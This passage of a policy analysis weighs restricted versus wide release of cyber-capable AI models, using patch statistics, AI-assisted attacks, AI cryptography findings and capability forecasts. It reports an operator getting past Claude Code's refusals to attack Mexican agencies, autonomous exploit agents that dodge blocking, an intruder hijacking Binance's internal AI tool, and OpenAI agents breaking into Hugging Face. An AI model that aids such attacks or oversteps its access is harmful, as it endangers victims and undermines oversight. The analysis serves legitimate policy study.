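| Reviewed candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers had acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 629 |

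The outside firms had reviewed only 17 per cent of the candidates, and maintainers had patched 12 per cent of what they received. In May they had patched 14 per cent (75 of 530), but that figure covered only serious flaws. The confirmation rate is high, at 94 per cent, but it includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks even these figures make the project look more successful than it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his analysis of Anthropic's public ledger, which lists 7,349 findings. Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and only 217 fixes. VulnCheck had counted 202 fixes in September, so the ledger gained 15 in about two months.

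Anthropic's total of 629 patches is nearly three times as high, and the company had not replied to the magazine's questions when the article appeared. Garrity divides the fixes by all 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody has checked yet, so the result looks worse than it is. But even 629 patches in seven months is few for a programme meant to repair software before attackers catch up.

After the May report, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing a description of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The ledger partly addresses the complaint by giving each finding a cryptographic fingerprint, so outsiders can later check that the company did not alter its account.

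The bottleneck was human labour, because someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, write a report, design a patch and test it. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, and said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Both practices speed up reporting by leaving more of the checking to maintainers. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, had received 45 reports and analysed 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low-severity ones.

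Companies that own their code have fixed flaws much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Hackaday reports that Microsoft has shipped more than 5,100 security fixes this year, compared with about 100 a month last year. AI tools found many of these flaws, but Microsoft's total does not show how many came from Mythos Preview or how many customers have installed the fixes. Early access therefore seems to prevent the most intrusions when it goes to organisations that can repair and update their own software. When volunteers do the repairs, a model that is better at finding flaws mostly adds to the number waiting to be fixed.

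### What AI has contributed to real attacks

Most attacks that companies have documented use familiar methods, with AI speeding up some of the work. CSIS describes how one skilled operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 using Claude Code and ChatGPT. The operator directed every stage, while the models sped up work on exploits and surveyed hundreds of servers. Claude Code refused at first, but the operator got past the refusals and began the live attack within 40 minutes.

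North Korean workers who take remote jobs under false identities have used AI to invent personas, disguise their faces in video interviews and do the coding. The Russian group APT28 built a language model into malware called LAMEHUG, but the security company CrowdStrike judged it not significantly more effective or sophisticated than ordinary malware.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which an AI agent reportedly did most of the work, from surveying targets to extracting data. The agent was probably working for a Chinese state-sponsored group.

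In 2026 there were more signs of AI in exploit development. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports on two cryptocurrency thefts in April that netted almost $600 million. TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency, thinks the attackers used AI to choose targets and design exploits. In May, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) described the first criminal zero-day exploit that Google's threat researchers believed AI had helped to develop. Google said that the criminals had planned a wide-scale attack and that its early discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack.

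Agents were also running longer stretches of an attack by themselves. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes Google's investigation of an intruder who took over an organisation's cloud servers and ran a group of AI agents on them. The intruder planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed their own technical problems and changed internet addresses to avoid being blocked. As of September, Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack.

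Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a system Google found on an unprotected server. When the maker of a popular web application announces a patch, the system compares the old and new code, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it, with no human involved. The server also held data stolen from victims.

That finding is narrower than the headlines about it. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that the system attacks flaws that already have patches, not zero-days, though slow patching still makes such attacks profitable. Google has not said how many victims there were, or established that the stolen data came from the system's own exploits.

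Attackers can now exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes a campaign in August against PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. The campaign began four days after two flaws were disclosed and hit hundreds of organisations. The attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to choose targets. Once inside, the attacker took control of a victim's whole network within minutes. When attackers began exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH in November, the US government gave its own agencies three days to patch it. An organisation that takes weeks to install an update would be too slow in both cases.

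The totals are less clear. Google counted an average of 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. Garrity reported on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws had not grown year on year in the first half of 2026, although far more flaws were being disclosed. Both findings can be true, because Garrity counted every kind of exploited flaw and stopped in June, before the August jump. One unusual month could also be chance. Neither source counted victims, so a flaw that attackers use against hundreds of organisations counts only once.

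These cases are better evidence about B than about A. The operator in Mexico and several of the groups that Google tracks used models that anyone could already pay for, and exploit_agent used both commercial models and models running on private machines. Criminals also steal access to models. Google's incident responders dealt with break-ins where attackers ran up AI bills of more than $100,000 a day on a victim's account, and underground shops resell such access. A new release adds only what a stronger model lets these people do beyond what they can already do with existing models.

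### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The next day The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported no evidence of AI in the attack. In its own account, published on 3 November, Binance mentioned an AI tool, but not one that the attackers had brought with them.

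Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) sets out the steps.

1. In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets installed a tampered copy of a common software installer. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the team.
2. In September they contacted another engineer through a recruitment site, held two rounds of fake interviews and asked for a coding exercise. The code carried malware that Binance's security software did not recognise.
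3. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. One of these held a token that allowed its holder to deploy software.
4. On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a script that reached the service which approves withdrawals.

The FBI blamed a North Korean group. North Korea rejected the accusation, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

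The Jerusalem Post interviewed Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, for *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. According to the summary in UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, Segal thinks the new element was an attacker turning the victim's own AI tool against it. The infected installer, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad permissions did not require a language model.

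If Segal is right, the theft is poor evidence for withholding a model because of its attack capability. But it points to a harm that the calculation above leaves out. Companies that adopt AI tools give them access to internal systems, and an intruder who reaches such a tool may gain the same access. Wider release could therefore make some victims easier to attack, even if no attacker uses the new model. Companies can reduce this danger by limiting what their tools may do, but restricting release would not impose those limits.

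### What the absence of a disaster shows

No model release is yet known to have led to an AI-driven attack on the scale people feared in April, such as a prolonged power or banking outage. How much this proves depends on how soon one would have expected such an attack.

Claude Fable 5, the first model of Mythos Preview's class on public sale, has been available for about five months in total without a disaster. If the chance of a disaster were 50 per cent in each month of public access, the probability of five months without one would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, so that estimate now looks badly wrong. If the chance were 10 per cent a month, the probability would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so there is little reason to revise that estimate. Yet 10 per cent a month amounts to a 72 per cent chance over a year, which would be an enormous risk.

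As with GPT-2, the release was cautious, so the lack of reported attacks is only limited evidence that release adds little harm. Attacks also take time to prepare. The Binance thieves needed more than four months from the first infected computer to the theft, so an attack that began this autumn might not be visible until next year.

Supporters of restriction cannot treat the quiet months as proof that it worked either, because the months would have been just as quiet if the models had added little to what attackers could already do. More detailed evidence can help distinguish the two explanations. A planned attack that defenders stopped by repairing a flaw they had found through early access would suggest that restriction helped, while attackers obtaining a restricted model and achieving no more with it than before would suggest that the model added little.

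### Wide access or a head start

Matthew Ferren, who previously worked on cyber strategy at the US Defense Department, argues for wide access in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. The Council on Foreign Relations published the piece in June, while Anthropic's two newest models were switched off. Ferren wants as many defenders as possible to have these tools, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way".

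Ferren expects adversaries to get such models anyway, by jailbreaking public ones, gaining illicit access to restricted ones or building their own, and cites estimates that China's best models are three to eight months behind. Defenders therefore need to repair as much software as they can in that time, and those without access to the models will repair less. Ferren compares wider access to open-source software and to bug bounties, where companies pay outsiders who report flaws, because both expose weaknesses but leave everyone better protected.

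Ferren supports some restrictions, including tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and measures against copying American models. Ferren also asks the government to help pay for defenders' access, because AI companies that sell shares to the public may stop subsidising it.

Those who argue for a head start accept most of this but would give the model to selected defenders before everyone else. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. Until then, a small group of defenders can protect many customers, because one fix by a software supplier protects everyone who installs it.

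In the invented example, the choice between trusted access and a full release depends on how many of the 70 intrusions selected partners could prevent without a wider release. If they could prevent 50, trusted access would lower the total by 50, while a full release would lower it by only 30, because it prevents 70 intrusions but adds 40. If the partners could prevent only 10, a full release would be better. At 30, the two options would be equally good. So when trusted access is possible, it is a mistake to defend a wide release by showing only that it is better than withholding the model from everyone.

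Ferren's best reply concerns organisations outside the group, such as a hospital or a local water company. A supplier's patch does not help them find their own badly configured machines, test an update before installing it or notice an intruder. When Anthropic had admitted about two hundred organisations, it itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. This is a strong argument for quickly expanding trusted access to people who run and repair systems, but a weaker one for release to everyone, because Glasswing's open-source results suggest that more people searching for flaws would add reports faster than volunteers could deal with them.

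Both sides need faster patching. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes combining trusted access with rapid repair, and calls for Congress to fund open-source maintainers, small businesses and local utilities. In the invented example, if faster patching raised the number of intrusions prevented each month from 20 to 70, the extra 50 would exceed the 40 that withholding the model would avoid.

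## Deciding about risks that nobody has identified

The estimates so far concern intrusions, which attackers have carried out for decades and security companies count. A new model may also cause a kind of harm that nobody has estimated. OpenAI relied partly on this possibility when it released GPT-5.6 in phases. Such a reason is hard to check because whoever gives it cannot say what the harm would be.

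### Known odds, unknown odds and unlisted harms

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people know the odds and "uncertainty" for cases where they do not. A fire insurer can set a price using records of millions of houses, even though it cannot predict which houses will burn next year. An AI company can likewise measure how often its classifier blocks harmless requests. Nobody has comparable data on the odds that a released model will lead to a week-long power cut, though such an event is easy to describe.

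Risk assessments omit some harms because nobody has thought of them. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants for refrigerators. They checked whether the gases were flammable or poisonous and found that they were neither. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Nobody in 1930 had estimated the probability of that harm, because nobody had foreseen it.

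Many decision theorists think these distinctions make no difference to what anyone should do. A person who has to act can always say at what odds they would bet on a power cut, and those odds imply a probability. They can also add "something not on this list" to the list and give it a probability. Laplace's rule offers a rough estimate. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, the rule sets the chance that it will happen in the next one at 1/(*n* + 2). If fifty comparable models had come out without a serious surprise (an invented figure), the chance of one with the next model would be 1 in 52, or about 2 per cent.

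The rule treats the fifty-first model as the same kind of thing as the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it is far more capable. The exercise still has some use, because someone who puts the chance at 30 per cent has to explain what makes this model so different.

### What a failed test leaves open

A model that breaks into a test machine can break into machines of that kind, but one that fails does not necessarily lack the ability. The testers may have given it poor tools, asked in the wrong way or stopped too soon. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests therefore set a lower bound on a model's abilities and never an upper one. In one benchmark they cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows. With better tools from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent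 at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

Those testers at least knew they were looking for buffer overflows. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. It gives the example of a hundred tests for lying. A single lie would prove that the model can lie, but a hundred honest answers wouldn't rule it out. A model that lied in 3 per cent of such situations would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all hundred.

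Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million requests. Ten thousand tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of showing it, but a service with ten million requests a day would produce it about ten times a day. This is one reason users discover things that developers miss. CFG reports that ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and that two researchers later found odd words, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", that made it give nonsensical answers. The discovery was harmless, but a tester is unlikely to have thought of trying that word.

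Testers can sometimes estimate how many unexpected behaviours they have missed. Suppose two teams work separately, and one finds 20 behaviours and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 20, so it seems to catch about half of all such behaviours, and its 15 findings suggest a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both teams use similar methods, and it doesn't cover harms that neither team would recognise. Even so, a small overlap is a clear sign that many behaviours remain to be found.

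Developers also look for warning signs, which are easier abilities expected to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that a single improvement could bring both at once, or that the dangerous abilities could follow too soon for anyone to run a test in between. They conclude that tests should not be the main way of ensuring safety.

For misuse by people, however, they accept that tests could work in principle, if the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out the model's abilities. That condition is easier to meet when the company keeps the weights private and gives its testers a version without safeguards. Whoever decides on a release needs to know only what users could get the model to do before the company could react, and testing can establish that better than it can establish everything the model could ever do.

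### Hacking skill that came with training in coding

To repair a bug, a programmer has to work out which input makes the program misbehave, and why. Someone writing an exploit starts with the same work. A company that trains a model to find and fix faults in code is therefore also training some of the skills a hacker needs. This helps explain how Mythos Preview became so good at attacks without any specific training in them.

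The case is often used as an example of an unexpected ability, but developers had already identified this kind of harm and had cyber thresholds for it. The size and timing of the jump in ability surprised people. In Knight's terms, this was uncertainty about a known kind of harm.

Anthropic also found the skill before release using its existing tests, so the case provides little evidence about whether testers would notice a similar jump in an ability they were not measuring.

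### The cryptographic results of November and December 2026

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers can agree on a secret key even if strangers are listening, because some mathematical problems are easy to set but hard to solve. For example, a computer can instantly multiply two prime numbers of several hundred digits, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in any practical time. Nobody has proved that such a method cannot exist. People trust the system because experts have tried to break it for decades and failed. A capability test that a model fails provides the same kind of evidence, but much less of it.

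A large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption because it would solve certain problems far faster than ordinary machines. Nobody has built one yet, but in 2024 the US standards body NIST published post-quantum encryption standards, designed to withstand such machines, and organisations are now switching to them.

Two separate sets of AI discoveries about cryptography became public within a week. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices with extra algebraic structure. This structure makes the standards efficient but may also help an attacker. Unreleased Claude models had found a way for a quantum computer to solve some of these problems faster.

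CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, explains why this does not break the standards. If *n* is the size of each structured block, the time the method needs grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks. At that size, the new method needs vastly more computation than previously known attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be nowhere near enough to break the smallest versions.

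Anthropic had shared the results with several of these cryptographers two weeks earlier. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the company called the main result a limited signal that structured lattices might have further weaknesses, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

The other set of discoveries concerns encryption that people use now, and far less about it is public. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a joint statement. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But that same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their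 move to post-quantum encryption.

The broadcaster CNA reported that the White House repeated the reassurance on 3 December, after its AI task force met six companies. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed in London the same day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that he had learned of it through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, but he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery.

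OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged on 5 December that they had made the discoveries. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The NIST standards are unaffected. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods and will move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027.

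It is unclear how close anyone is to a working attack. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because China might steal it, and VandeHei could not establish whether they all paused. VandeHei goes further than the companies' statement and does not name sources for this. But the two accounts are compatible, because a mathematical weakness can greatly reduce the computing power an attack needs and still leave the attack impractical.

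As with hacking, people had already identified the general danger, since cryptographers have always worried that somebody would find a better method. But nobody could have predicted which algorithms would turn out weak, or when. The episode supports the idea that time before release can be useful, because specialists used it to find something important. However, two laboratories found weaknesses independently, so a third might too, and holding back the American models would not stop that laboratory.

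A hold would also not protect messages that spies have already copied. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later. A short hold could not cover the whole switch to new encryption either, since the British deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Withholding the method is a narrower measure than withholding a model, and it takes nothing away from ordinary users. But it works only as long as no released model can rediscover the method for someone who asks.

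### When to choose the least bad worst case

If nobody can give the odds, a decision-maker might follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to every decision, the rule would be absurd, because it would forbid even crossing a road. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapts conditions from John Rawls under which the rule is reasonable.

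1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they would reject could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. All the outcomes they consider are realistic, and not merely conceivable.

Unidentified risk clearly meets the condition about probabilities. Whether it meets the condition about gains depends on how long the restriction lasts. Most users lose little from a three-week delay, but defenders would lose a great deal from a year's delay. Both release and restriction can meet the condition about unacceptable outcomes. If a rival's model could reach attackers during a long restriction, while hospitals are still waiting for the tools to repair their systems, then restriction also has an unacceptable worst case, and maximin no longer clearly favours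 it.

Realism is the hardest condition to meet, since nobody can judge whether an outcome is realistic without a description of it. A defender of the hold can reply that the evidence may be about what makes surprises likely. If a model was trained in a new way or is far ahead of its predecessor, there is a realistic reason to expect abilities that testers have not looked for. There is very little reason to expect them in a slightly improved version of a model that millions of people already use. On this view, unidentified risk can justify holding back some new models, but not every one.

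Daniel Steel, another philosopher, adds a consistency test in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). A precaution fails this test if the principle used to justify it would also forbid it. Suppose an official holds back a model because nobody can rule out that releasing it would cause a disaster. Nobody can rule out that holding it back would cause one either, so the same principle forbids holding it back.

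The official can avoid this problem by requiring more evidence, such as a known mechanism for serious harm, before ruling out either release or restriction. Withholding a model from everybody for a year would probably still be ruled out, because it is well known that rivals would catch up while software stayed unrepaired. Giving the model only to vetted defenders for a month would be easier to justify, since it is much harder to describe how that month would lead to a disaster.

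### Unknown dangers of restriction

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, applied strictly, forbids every option, including doing nothing. People overlook this because they notice the dangers of a new thing more readily than the dangers of going without it. CFCs, whose damage to the ozone layer was not foreseen, also illustrate his point. They replaced coolants such as ammonia and methyl chloride, which had killed people when they leaked. A ban on CFCs in 1930 would have protected the ozone layer but left those gases in home refrigerators.

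Restrictions on AI can also have effects that nobody listed in advance. A model that a company withholds from the public usually stays in use inside the company, where fewer outsiders can see what it does. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during this kind of internal use. Partial secrecy can also do damage. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that, days before the lattice papers appeared, a single unexplained link set off fears that AI had broken the encryption of banks and messaging apps.

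The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, later asked why Anthropic had left it to people like him to reassure the public. The government's warnings then made matters worse. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that Bitcoin plunged as investors tried to make sense of it. Few people would have foreseen a fall in the price of Bitcoin as a danger of withholding research.

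Sunstein is right that there are unknown dangers on both sides, but they do not necessarily cancel out. During a one-month hold, most people keep using the tools they already had, whose dangers they know fairly well. A new model with published weights changes the world in ways nobody has yet seen, and its maker cannot take it back. This difference shrinks as the hold gets longer, because rivals and attackers keep making progress. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophe, provided that people account for their costs and the new risks they create.

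### The value of waiting

Economists have a more exact argument for delay. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently considered choices that nobody can undo, such as building in a wild valley. If better information may arrive later, anyone who builds now gives up the chance to use it. That loss is easy to overlook, but it should count even for someone who is not especially cautious and cares only about average results.

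This example applies the idea to an AI model, using invented numbers. The model would bring a benefit *B* of 10 in each of two periods. It has a hidden flaw with probability *p* = 0.03, and if it does, releasing it causes an irreversible loss *L* of 500. The company can release it now, or test it for one period and release it only if the tests find nothing. If the flaw exists, the tests find it with probability *q*.

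Releasing now is worth 2*B* − *pL*, which is 20 − 15, or 5. If the company waits, it gives up the first period's benefit. It gets the second period's benefit unless the tests find a flaw, which has probability *pq*. It suffers the loss if the tests miss a flaw, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*). Waiting is therefore worth *B*(1 − *pq*) − *p*(1 − *q*)*L*.

| Chance *q* that the tests find an existing flaw | Value of waiting (releasing now is worth 5) |
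|---|---|
| 0 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 |
| 0.68 | about 5 |
| 0.8 | 6.76 |
| 1 | 9.7 |

Waiting is better only if *pq*(*L* − *B*) is greater than *B*. The left side is the chance of finding a flaw multiplied by the resulting saving, which is the loss minus the second period's benefit. The right side is the one period's benefit that waiting gives up. With these numbers, *q* has to exceed about 0.68.

When *q* is zero, the company waits, learns nothing, and takes the same gamble for half the benefit. A one-year hold on CFCs in 1930 would have been like this. Nobody was looking for damage to the ozone layer, and it was 1957 before James Lovelock invented the instrument that first detected CFCs in the open air. A hold justified by unidentified risk therefore needs a plan that includes people who will look for problems, enough access for them to find any, and someone who will act on what they report.

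This requirement still holds if hidden flaws are thought to be more likely. If *p* is 0.06, releasing now is worth −10, which is worse than never releasing the model, worth 0. Waiting is better than never releasing it only if *q* is again above about 0.68. If *p* is 0.02 or less, even a perfect test does not justify the delay. Laplace's rule gives a figure just below 0.02, so small disagreements about *p* can reverse the decision.

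Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered information that arrives while the valley stays as it is. With AI models, much of the information comes from use, as ChatGPT's million users showed. Keeping a model entirely inside the company may therefore give a low *q* for the harms that worry people most, those nobody thought to test for.

Nobody can measure *q* directly for unlisted harms, but a company can show how hard it looked. CIRG asks AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which cryptographic systems withstood the attempts and how much effort went into each. The same kind of record would help anyone judging a hold, because finding nothing is much stronger evidence after two hundred specialists have worked for a month than after one team has rerun its usual tests.

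### Why this need not block every model for ever

The argument from unidentified risk applies to every new model. Critics object that it could justify restricting a model indefinitely, because no amount of testing reduces the chance of an unimagined flaw to zero.

The objection works against anyone who demands proof of safety, but not against the calculation above, because a search that finds nothing lowers *p*, the chance of a hidden flaw. After one period of tests with *q* at 0.8, *p* falls from 3 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Even if the model still had two periods of use ahead of it, another hold could not then prevent enough expected harm to justify the delay. The same calculation that justified the first hold therefore justifies ending it, as long as the tests were a real search for flaws.

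Staged release can improve the search for flaws. Suppose the company's own tests have a *q* of only 0.5, so that waiting is worth 2.35 and releasing now is better. The company could instead give the model to vetted users for the first period. If this brings a tenth of the usual benefit and, where there is a flaw, a tenth of the damage, but raises *q* to 0.8, it is worth 6.56, more than either waiting or releasing now. The assumption about damage is the weakest, because for some flaws a single careless or dishonest user could cause most of the loss, and a small first stage would then be nearly as dangerous as a full release.

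If the company can withdraw the model, it has less reason to wait. Suppose that switching off a hosted service as soon as trouble appears would cut the loss from 500 to 100. Releasing now would then be worth 17, while waiting would be worth at most 9.7, even with perfect tests. The company would do better to release now, watch the service closely and be ready to switch it off. Nobody can switch off open weights, so their loss stays at 500 and waiting can still be worthwhile.

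Officials and companies may let a restriction continue because only ending it requires a decision. An expiry date addresses this by ending the restriction unless someone gives a new reason to keep it. The possibility of a risk that nobody has thought of should not count as a new reason, because it already existed when the restriction began.

Whoever imposes the hold should also state in advance what kinds of findings would extend it, even though they cannot name the harm itself. One such finding could be that vetted users get the model to do something dangerous that its developer's tests had suggested it could not do. Another could be that two independent teams report serious problems with hardly any overlap, which would mean that many more remain.

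VandeHei reports that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several models without explaining why it keeps this oversight secret. Concern about unidentified risks may have been one reason for these decisions. But if officials do not publish a plan for finding such risks, an expiry date or a trigger, outsiders cannot tell whether a hold is meant to allow time for investigation or could go on indefinitely.

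## Deciding how long to hold a model back

The right expiry date for a hold depends on three things that nobody knows when the hold begins: when some model will gain the next dangerous ability, when a rival or open-weight model will match the one on hold, and when defenders will have patched most of their systems. If defenders finish patching before a matching model appears, the hold has served its purpose and can end. If the matching model appears first, attackers can use it, and a longer hold mainly hurts the defenders who are still waiting for access. The next dangerous ability will start the problem again, perhaps before defenders have dealt with the last one.

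### When the next dangerous ability will appear

Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's average accuracy at predicting text. They have no theory for predicting particular skills from this improvement, so they mostly learn what a model can do by testing it. The Chinese company Z.ai had this experience in August with GLM-5.3, which used the same base model as GLM-5.2 but had more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, and Z.ai said that cyber skills had improved faster than it expected.

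Forecasters extend past trends. AISI estimates how long each of its short cyber tasks would take a human expert, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. It revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

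METR, a research non-profit, makes similar estimates for tasks that mostly involve software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so these estimates lead to very different forecasts.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to go from 2-hour to 16-hour tasks |
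|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 (cyber) | 8 months | 2.8-fold | 24 months |
| AISI, February 2026 (cyber) | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 14 months |
| METR, November 2026 (largely software) | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 11 months |

METR's figure is only a rough guide to hacking, because METR's tasks are not cyberattacks and the figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. But the two AISI rows describe the same skill, and a planner who switched from one to the other would have moved the expected date forward by ten months.

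The starting point is uncertain too. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI cannot use them to measure how far the model's horizon extends. The research firm Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it raised the token budget from two million to ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months. A forecast based on the smaller budget would therefore predict a given horizon ten months after an attacker who can pay for the larger budget had reached it.

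The trend may also be speeding up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. AISI acknowledges that its data cannot show when AI will reach any particular threshold. It later expected that no model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy, which was also wrong.

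### When a rival will match the model

A laboratory usually learns how good a rival's model is when the rival releases it. Anthropic forecast that rivals would take 6 to 12 months to match Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber had matched it on some measures by early June, according to the newsletter MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos*. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the first comparable open-weight model, around the end of August, about 145 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

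In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that attackers now have access to a model of this kind. GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. It was probably still weaker, since Z.ai reported 105 successes on ExploitGym within a two-hour budget, against 157 for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai adjusted the time limit for the model's speed. Even so, such a model became available sooner than Anthropic had forecast, which is more dangerous than an error in the other direction. Anyone who had planned repairs around the middle of the forecast range would have been about four months late.

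Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months this summer, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on AISI's short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, but on the simulated company network it got only as far as one released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

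In October, Epoch AI's Barry found a slightly longer lag of six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back that far from October and arrive at around the time Mythos Preview was announced. This figure is therefore consistent with an open-weight model catching up in less than five months. A lag measured this way grows every day until a better open-weight model is published, then drops suddenly. A planner who treats six to seven months as a guaranteed head start could suddenly have two months less than planned.

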